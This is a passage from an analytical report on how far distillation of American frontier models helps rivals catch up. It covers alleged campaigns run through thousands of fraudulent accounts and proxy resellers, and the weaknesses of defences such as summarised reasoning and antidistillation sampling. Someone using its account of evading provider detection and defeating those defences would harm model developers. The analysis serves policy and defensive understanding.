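| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +2.58 | 0.23 | +2.44 | 0.15 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.83 | 0.20 |

The gains shrink as the student grows, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost about a point on mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation helps most below 2 billion parameters. But the gaps between neighbouring models shrink too, and on code the student recovers about the same share of the gap at each size. The numbers at the bottom of the table are also uncertain. The two larger models started less than two points apart on mathematics, a gap far too small to give a meaningful ratio, and a gain of 1.83 points on code is three more problems solved out of 164. The researchers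 also used a lighter form of fine-tuning on the larger students, because full fine-tuning didn't fit on their hardware.

A second measurement in the same work is probably more informative about the effect of student size. The researchers took 1,000 correct solutions, showed each student the first quarter, half or three quarters of one, and checked whether it could complete the solution. The smallest student succeeded 71% of the time, the 1.7-billion-parameter student 85%, and the 4-billion-parameter student 92%. These rates measure whether a student can follow a solution it is given, before any distillation, so they are not values of r. But they suggest that a larger student can use more of what a teacher writes. Most of the improvement came on solutions that the smallest student couldn't continue.

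A larger student is better able to learn from a teacher, but it usually has less left to learn from one that is only slightly ahead. It is unclear how those two effects balance for a model hundreds of times larger. Li and colleagues also used the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which a rival using a commercial API can't get.

### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

A developer can try to lower r without closing its API, usually by returning only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a company document, Anthropic also has a smaller model paraphrase Claude's remarks between tool calls. Anthropic tested the two defences by fine-tuning student models on transcripts from real use. With the defences on, the students learned clearly less about agentic coding and hacking, but the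 results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

The other approach is to alter the text. In antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, the developer shifts the teacher's choice of words towards ones that should harm a student, while trying to keep the answers right. Allouah and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, where it lowered the open-weight teacher's accuracy by about five points and nearly tripled the time it took to write an answer. A student trained on the altered text in the ordinary way reached 34%, against about 57% without the defence, but a student that gave more weight to the more useful answers reached 52%. Measured against the undefended teacher, the defence cut r from 0.65 to 0.39 with ordinary training and to 0.59 with weighted training. The researchers' own defence, which takes less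 compute, performed about the same. The student reached 39% with ordinary training and 49% with weighted training.

Libon and colleagues found the same weakness in antidistillation sampling in a different way. The defence seemed to cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but the loss shrank to a few percent when they assumed the distiller could make more queries. How well a defence appears to work therefore depends partly on how much effort the distiller is assumed to make.

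These tests all ended with distillation, but a serious rival would keep training the student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) added reinforcement learning after distillation. Students trained on a teacher's altered text started out behind those trained on the unaltered text, but nearly caught up afterwards. The exception was an alteration so heavy that it cut the teacher's own performance by 86%, and no developer would sell a model that degraded.

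Showing only summaries of the reasoning offered little more protection. The researchers could test this directly with an open-weight teacher, and students that learned from summarised reasoning did about as well as students that learned from the full traces, at least on the two harder mathematics tests. They found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but had no full traces from Gemini for comparison.

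This casts some doubt on Anthropic's test, which Javaheri and colleagues list among those that stopped too early. The clear drop in what students learned might narrow with more training. The doubt is limited because their students had at most 3 billion parameters and worked only on mathematics, while Anthropic tested coding and hacking. OpenAI's comparison of traces with summaries also used coding and security work. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to hold for agents as well, but they haven't tested it. Even if a rival can undo the defence, summaries may still slow it down, because they give it extra work and reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power.

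They are more hopeful about defences that look for patterns across many queries, and about refusing to answer questions on whole subjects. Their example of such refusals is Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block cybersecurity questions and reportedly stopped a rival from copying its hacking skills. A released model that won't answer questions in a field is about as hard to distill in that field as an unreleased one.

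### From small students to frontier models

A real distillation campaign differs from these experiments in ways that push r in both directions.

Laboratory experiments differ from real distillation campaigns in several ways that suggest their figures are too low. The students are small, and larger ones can follow more of a teacher's reasoning. The training sets are also small, ranging from about a hundred examples to several thousand. Anthropic counts a campaign as successful only if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts, and has accused three Chinese companies of collecting millions. A rival would also train its student further after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning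 made it solve them more reliably.

The choice of tests has the opposite effect. GSM8K is an old and easy benchmark, and the largest values of r come from it or from equally simple programming tasks. Leading developers are ahead of their rivals on tasks such as long coding jobs, where a student has to learn much more than how to lay out a calculation. The same student that recovered 0.65 of the gap on easy problems recovered 0.23 on MATH. When both models score close to the maximum on a test, the gap is too small for r to mean much. An informative r for a frontier model would have to come from tests on which it still outscores its rivals.

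There is some work on tests of that kind, but it mostly doesn't settle the question. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) trained students on more than 200,000 recorded sessions of two Chinese models working as coding agents. The students solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and 36.8% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Those are good scores for distilled models, but working out how much of them came from the teachers also requires the students' scores before training and the teachers' own scores.

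r also compares the student with itself before any training, whereas a rival that couldn't query the teacher would still train its model with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that in almost all cases, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy more than distillation alone. The rival could therefore have closed part of the gap that distillation closes by using more computing power. When a model is unreleased, the rival loses only what the teacher's answers would have added to its own best effort. That is probably less than r suggests, especially for a rival with plenty of chips.

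No single value of r is defensible, but we can exclude the extremes. Values near 1 come from students that share their teacher's starting weights, which no outside rival's model does. Negative values come from careless training or from a teacher with little to teach, and a competent company would abandon the attempt. The remaining results come from students that are smaller than their teachers and learn from a teacher that is clearly ahead. Their r ranges from about 0.1, on hard mathematics with the stricter baseline, to about 0.65, on easy word problems. The code results, at 0.15 to 0.20, are near the bottom of that range.

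So 0.1 to 0.65 is a reasonable range to try in a calculation, but it is not a confidence interval. All of these experiments used students far smaller than frontier models, and a well-run campaign with millions of exchanges might do better than any of them. If the harder tests are the better guide, the lower half of the range is more plausible for the skills that set the leading models apart.

Even an exact r would measure the share of a test-score gap that distillation closes, not the share of the time that separates two companies. The last points on a test tend to be the hardest to gain, so a student model that has closed half the gap in points may still have most of the work left.

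## Distillation campaigns against released models

The only evidence on how many months distillation saves a rival comes from real campaigns, in which Chinese developers allegedly sent American models millions of questions and trained their own models on the answers. This evidence is messier than laboratory evidence because American companies hold most of it, publish little of it, and compete with the companies they accuse.

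### The accusations

Anthropic gave the first detailed account on 23 February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google complained of distillation attacks the same month, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* describes a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, which Google did not attribute to a named company. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it knew of, in a letter that Reuters saw (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of a distillation attack, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes.

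| Accused | Accuser | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Google | Reported February 2026 | Over 100,000 | Not given | 1–2.5 |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) | 130–325 |
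| Alibaba | Anthropic | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 290–720 |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | OpenAI | Peak on 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 on those two days | 4,000, rising to 15,000 by 28 July | 0.2–0.4 |

The table's last column assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in every row, a guess by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he used it to estimate a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax.

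Lambert's team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens and would consider ten times as much reasonable. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used only 6.4 billion. So MiniMax and Alibaba seem to have collected more than enough to fine-tune a large model, while the data DeepSeek collected from Claude was smaller than R1's whole fine-tuning set. Lambert expects that data to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspects that a small team gathered it without much of the company knowing. Lambert warns, however, that quantity is a crude measure of impact.

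According to Anthropic's February account, the three companies sought different things from Claude. DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and to produce versions of politically sensitive answers that Chinese censors would accept. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and AI agents that can operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, and had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot.

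The traffic from each account can look normal on its own. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A campaign shows up as repetition, with hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

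Anthropic gives some grounds for its attributions. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI gives much less support for its claim that people working for Moonshot ran the core cluster. It does not know whether all the activity was connected, and CyberScoop notes that it published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information "for security reasons".

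China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry also called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, which defends the practice rather than denying it. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued similarly in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder.

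Chinese researchers have been quite open about training on the outputs of American models. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. There is therefore little serious doubt that Chinese developers train on American outputs. The open questions are who ran a particular set of accounts and how much the data improved a particular model.

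### Leakage starts on the day of release

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The day before the new model's release, MiniMax had the accounts, proxies and prompts but could not get any answers from it. Once the model was released, MiniMax could get as many answers as Anthropic failed to block. This is strong, direct evidence that distillation of a model starts at release. It also shows that MiniMax considered the newer model's answers worth switching for. More than half the traffic stayed on the older model, however, and Anthropic does not explain why. Perhaps the older model was good enough for some tasks, or cheaper.

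The US government's account fits the same pattern. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named two more Chinese developers, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each company had used. StepFun collected its data between late 2025 and early 2026, and the models listed for it include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had only come out in November and December 2025.

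Alibaba's campaign ran while Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations, and it ended four days before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use. Chen and Zhang report that Anthropic nonetheless described distillation in its letter as a way for China to reach Mythos Preview's capabilities faster. The fraudulent accounts could presumably query only the models on general sale. If so, Anthropic must have meant that answers from weaker Claude models help a rival build a stronger one. That is plausible, but distilling Mythos Preview itself would be faster.

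### The gap in months

A rival that starts distilling a model on the day of its release does not necessarily catch up right away. A rival's lag is usually measured by how long ago the leading developers had a model as good as the rival's best one today.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most careful estimate, but it covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On the same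 attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

The short tasks give the lower end of AISI's 4-to-7-month figure, and the long attacks give the upper end. The equivalent range for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months. AISI puts less trust in the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. But leading models are probably furthest ahead on long tasks, so seven months may be the better estimate of how far behind a rival is.

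The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, is the closest thing to a common scale for general ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score for Moonshot's K3, the strongest open-weight model at its launch in July 2026. The score fell between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and ahead of Google. Mowshowitz also reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how good K3 was after pretraining alone.

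| Model or period | What the estimate covers | Gap | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | General ability | About 8 months | Mowshowitz |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 6 months | Preliminary, cited by Mowshowitz |
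| Kimi K3 | General ability | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| Kimi K3 | Quality of pretraining | About 8 months | Greenblatt, cited by Mowshowitz |

The gap has narrowed by roughly two or three months since 2025, but not smoothly. Mowshowitz recalls that China looked a long way behind for a while after R1, and it looks further behind with each day that passes between Chinese releases.

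The narrowing means less than it appears to, because AI now advances faster and each month of delay covers more progress than it used to. Mowshowitz reckons that the old and new gaps represent a similar amount of capability. AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The gaps also understate the rival's delay, because they run from one release date to another and leave out any time that a leading developer spends with a finished model before releasing it.

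### Kimi K3 and the eighteen days

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, American officials had accused the company of stealing K3's abilities from Anthropic, and the September advisory states that Moonshot extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train the model. If that is right, K3 is the clearest example yet of a rival distilling a leading model and releasing a competitive product within weeks.

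K3 is a good model. It ranked first on a public leaderboard for web-interface code, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and came second to Fable 5 on a benchmark of debating skill. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails both models overall. The company ran all its own benchmarks at the maximum effort setting, and Mowshowitz suspects the scores modestly overstate how useful the model is in practice.

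K3's size explains much of the improvement. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, although only about 50 billion are active at a time. Moonshot also credits design changes for making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. On the Epoch index, K3 falls exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, whereas a sudden gain from distilling Fable 5 ought to have lifted it above the line. This is evidence against a special contribution from Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed over the years, because the earlier models had probably learned from American outputs too.

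Timing is the bigger problem for the official account. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Reported cutoff of K3's training data |
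| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws it |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI first notices low-level extraction of its own models |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 24–25 July | Peak of the campaign that OpenAI attributes partly to Moonshot |
| 27 July | Date by which Moonshot had promised K3's weights |
| 28 July | OpenAI shuts the campaign down |

Moonshot could therefore query Fable 5 for about 18 days, three in June and fifteen in July, which is plenty of time to collect data. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate the three June days alone would yield nearly two million. Lambert says the usual fine-tuning set is on the order of a million prompts.

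Moonshot would have had little time to use data from Fable 5. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes near the start of post-training. A developer then has to generate and filter more data before running a great deal of reinforcement learning. Data from June would have left Moonshot five weeks for all of this, and data from July at most two. On that timeline, Lambert concludes, Fable 5 as a teacher "likely had no impact" on K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

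That contradicts the advisory. The three agencies may have intelligence that Lambert lacks, but they do not say how they know, and other details in their document seem doubtful. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates to V3, but not within the dates given. The list of Moonshot's teachers has Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as separate entries, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

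Other researchers were sceptical from the start. In Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, they complained that officials had produced no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, judged K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026 and did not think its performance could be dismissed as the result of distillation. His praise probably deserves some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot.

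Both accounts may be partly true. Moonshot could well have gathered Fable 5 answers in June and July and used some of them in the last weeks of training, with little effect. Older Claude models are a far more likely source of whatever K3 learned from Anthropic. Moonshot had already had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, which left it five months to use them.

The campaign that OpenAI described in September cannot have helped K3 as launched, because it peaked eight days after the release. It was small, at about four prompts per user, but it targeted the hidden reasoning that distillers value most. The data might have gone into K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot released in October, but nobody has shown that it did.

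### Skills the teacher refuses to show

K3's one conspicuous weakness is its cyberattack ability. A week after its launch, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as reported in Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One private tester found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most security benchmarks, while another found it about level with GPT-5.5.

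A gap this large is odd in a model that codes so well, because finding flaws in code and writing code use many of the same skills. One hypothesis, which Mowshowitz found interesting, is that K3 learned mostly from Fable 5, which refuses hacking requests. If this were right, K3 would be a real example of the defence that Javaheri and colleagues were hopeful about, in which a model refuses to answer questions on whole subjects.

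The evidence for this idea is thin. The timing makes it doubtful that Fable 5 was the main teacher. The person who suggested the idea thought it more likely that open-weight models still have a long way to go in reasoning, and hacking may expose that sooner than web design does. Moonshot may also have deliberately limited K3's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's account of how it measured the newer model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this in October and could have done the same with K3 in July, but this doesn't show that it did.

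Biology offers a rough check on whether refusals kept skills from K3. K3 beat both Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in long computational-biology problems, and no earlier open-weight model had come close. Fable 5 refused most of the questions in that test, so K3 should have been weak there too if refusals had kept skills from it. K3 might have learned from another teacher that answered, or from Moonshot's own training.

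However, Anthropic warned in September that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). So refusals may deprive a rival of a cheap source of training data in a field, but they do not stop it from acquiring the skill.

### Main cause or one cause among several

Sources disagree about how much of China's catching up is due to distillation. The US official quoted by AsiaOne and the three agencies behind the advisory attribute the most to it, while people who build models or study the industry for a living attribute the least. The White House falls somewhere in between. Its April 2026 memorandum, reported by ASIS, an association of security professionals, accuses China of an industrial-scale campaign to extract American capabilities but accepts that copies made this way fall short of the originals.

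| Who | How much distillation explains |
|---|---|
| US official, in AsiaOne | The main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | The "critical core" of the companies' AI development |
| White House memorandum, April 2026 | Systematic extraction, though the copies do not match the originals |
| Mowshowitz, on K3 | Clearly part of the story and nowhere near all of it |
| Two people close to Chinese developers, in AsiaOne | One factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design |
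| Toner | A clear boost, but several other factors matter at least as much |
| Lambert | Useful at one stage of training, and becoming less important |

The case that distillation plays a large role is mostly about incentives. CNAS adds that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, which American developers buy in quantity, so Chinese developers may depend on American models to fill the gap. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urging Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". It also points out that once one Chinese company has distilled from an American model and published its own, every other Chinese company can distil from that one without any fake accounts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are therefore a poor guide to how much it has gained indirectly.

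Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after a visit to Chinese labs, agrees that data is the motive, but only for the independent companies. It says that labs inside a large technology group can train on the group's own usage data, and that none of them had been caught distilling. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, also in June, casts doubt on the last point. Alibaba's campaign is the largest known, but that does not prove Alibaba needed the data most, because it could afford a large campaign even if the data made only a small difference.

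Lambert argues that distillation plays a small role because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing part of a model's final performance, and a rival has to do most of that work on its own chips. Distillation still helps a lot when a company enters a field where it has no data, such as research-level physics. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some of the best open training sets came from smaller models. If that holds for large developers too, access to the newest American model matters less than the campaigns suggest.

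This is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's rush to use a new Claude model. MiniMax was presumably collecting agentic coding sessions. Claude was well ahead in that area, and Lambert expects distillation to help in such cases. Lambert builds open models and opposes heavy restrictions, so he has some stake in the matter, but his technical point holds regardless.

Followers can also keep up by adopting the leaders' ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Rivals could read about the first two and infer much about how reasoning models work from their behavior, without training on stolen answers.

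Comparing the models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and lag further behind on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if practical skills are easier to extract, but, as CNAS concedes, so would Chinese companies putting their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

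The two disagree partly because the US official was explaining why the gap had narrowed, while Toner was explaining why Chinese companies follow so closely at all. Distillation could be the main cause of the narrowing but only a minor reason the companies are so close. The later narrowing of two or three months also doesn't measure distillation's total effect. By the agencies' account, the campaigns began in late 2024, so the gap of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025 already included whatever distillation had achieved by then.

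Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation helps a developer catch up. Lambert doubts that the benefit will be easy to measure as a time gap, and CNAS and Epoch AI give token counts and some benchmark gains from small models. The closest thing to an estimate comes from combining two guesses about K3. Greenblatt guesses that its pretraining is about eight months behind. Mowshowitz guesses that the finished model is about six months behind, and that its post-training is closer than its pretraining partly because of distillation. If both are right, post-training made up about two months, and distillation accounts for part of that.

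This estimate is crude because it rests on two people's impressions of one model. It could be too low, because a company can also use distilled text in pretraining, where it would not show up in the difference. It may also be too high, since Moonshot's own reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. On this evidence, a reasonable guess is that distillation saved Moonshot a month or two on K3, though four months is possible.

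## What an unreleased model still gives away

Outsiders see some of what an unreleased model produces, so the premise that it leaks nothing needs to be checked for each channel.

A distiller needs a large number of outputs and control over the questions. Without that control, the outputs cover only what other people happened to ask, and a handful of outputs is too few to train on even if the questions are ideal. Anthropic recognised the February campaigns by both their volume and their narrow focus.

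| Channel | Who sees the output | Rough volume | Who picks the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published work, such as proofs | Everyone | Tens of millions of tokens | The developer |
| Software written by the model | Users of the software | Unknown, possibly large | The developer |
| Tests under a code name | Visitors to a website or customers of a reseller | From a few answers to millions | The visitors |
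| Outside evaluators, partners and governments | Small teams under contract | Hundreds of millions of tokens | The evaluators |
| News that a result is possible | Everyone | A few sentences | Nobody |
| Smaller released models that it helped to train | Anyone with an account | Billions of tokens | The rival |

### The mathematics papers as training data

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

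The papers would be somewhat useful to a distiller because each theorem and its proof can serve as a question and answer, the format that fine-tuning on text requires. OpenAI published the successes and left out the thousands of failures, so much of the filtering is already done. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the problems also have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

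There isn't much text, though. An earlier batch of ten results by an OpenAI model filled 249 pages, according to Quartz (2026), or about 25 pages each. At roughly 800 tokens a page, that makes 20,000 tokens per paper. The comparison with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies then looks like this:

| Source | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 722 papers | 20,000 tokens each | 14 million tokens |
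| 16 million exchanges | 1,000 tokens each | 16 billion tokens |
| 16 million exchanges | 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each (Lambert's guess) | 160 to 400 billion tokens |

Even assuming short exchanges, the campaigns collected about 1,100 times as much text as the papers contain. Under Lambert's guess, the ratio is between 11,000 and 28,000. Some papers are much longer than 25 pages (the one on the zeta function is 199 pages), but no plausible correction for length would close the gap. If the Lean code were ten times as long as the papers, the total would still be only about 160 million tokens.

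Nie and colleagues showed with 2,000 written solutions that the amount of data isn't all that matters, but a rival that wants to do research mathematics won't start from the same weights as its teacher model.

The papers leave out the model's working, which is the bigger problem for a distiller. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens. At that rate, the model wrote between 0.4 and 7.4 billion tokens for the 372 results, and the published papers amount to between 0.2% and 4% of that. The upper estimate of 7.4 billion tokens is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1, so publishing everything might have given OpenAI's rivals a substantial training set. OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning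 for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling those summaries reasoning traces.

The ratio is more extreme for the same model's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI says its agents used about 130 billion output tokens on it (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*), while outsiders received a paper and a Lean proof.

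A finished proof also looks much like the human-written mathematics that every large model has already read in pretraining. Another 722 papers would teach a rival's model some new theorems, but probably little about how to find more. The papers would be more useful as practice material. If each contains 20 intermediate results, a rival could create about 14,000 tasks that give its model part of a proof and reward it for completing the rest. Lean could check many of the answers. This would be worth doing, but Lambert puts the usual fine-tuning set at about a million prompts, and the model would improve mostly at mathematics.

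The rival also cannot choose the questions the model answers. One exception is OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems set by outside mathematicians. Ten answers can help a rival judge the model but are too few to train another one. An independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has since asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Following the first request would end this source of information for rivals, while following the second would let them learn slightly more from each result.

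### Code that ships

Toner notes that the leading companies increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work. Much of that work is programming, and some of the code reaches customers.

The best-documented example is again mathematical. In August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems and then wrote the Lean code that verifies the solutions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI published the code under an open-source licence, so anyone may reuse it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the model's release to early September. So for about five weeks, outsiders could train on code written by a model they couldn't query.

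Ordinary products are harder to distill from. An outsider usually can't tell which model wrote a given function, how much a human changed it, or what the instructions were. Commercial software often ships in a compiled form that hides the source code. Distillers most want a coding model's whole session, including the commands it ran, the errors it got and the repairs it tried, and the finished program contains none of that. Rivals already have plenty of good human code to train on, so even a large volume of code from an internal model probably adds little.

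### Code names and ranking sites

On a public ranking site, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Developers sometimes test a model on these sites before its launch. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2024 under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and Google's Nano Banana got its nickname from a similar test.

Here the distiller can choose the questions but not the model. If the new model appears in one comparison out of fifty, collecting 10,000 of its answers, about the minimum that Anthropic counts as a successful campaign, would take around 500,000 questions. The distiller would also have to work out which answers came from the new model. That is a lot of work to copy a model that will probably be on sale within weeks.

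Some code-name tests give away much more. In April 2025 OpenAI offered an early version of GPT-4.1 as "Quasar Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models through one API. A distiller could send it as many questions as the service allowed. Such a model is effectively released, so distillation can start with the test instead of the official launch. This doesn't help a rival who wants a model that the developer keeps internal, because the developer has no reason to test such a model on the public.

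### Evaluators with early access

Outside evaluators get much better material. Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* quotes METR, which measures what AI agents can do, on its independent assessment of an updated Claude model before the 2024 launch. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes also examined that model before launch. Evaluators choose their own questions and favour long tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

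An evaluation with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each, and 100,000 tokens per attempt would produce 200 million tokens. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that one thorough evaluation could generate more than ten times as much text as all the mathematics papers. The text would also be complete agent sessions, including failures, which is close to what MiniMax went to such lengths to collect. Its 2,000 transcripts would be fewer than Anthropic's 10,000, but a few evaluators' transcripts combined might reach that number.

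To read the evaluator's transcripts, a rival would have to hack the evaluator, bribe somebody or buy them, though a contract forbids the evaluator to sell them. Toner suggests that auditors could work inside the developer's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement, which would leave no copy elsewhere to steal. Otherwise, a rival could also look for the model's outputs on the evaluator's computers, which may be less secure than the developer's.

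Business partners are harder to police because there are more of them. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes buying third parties' conversations with AI models as harder to catch than direct distillation attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. Distillers can buy such conversations with an unreleased model only if its developer has given partners access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

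### Knowing that it can be done

OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions worth $1 million each. It set its internal model to work on all the open ones and had a solution to Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after launching the first agents. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, observed that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now trigger a massive AI effort.

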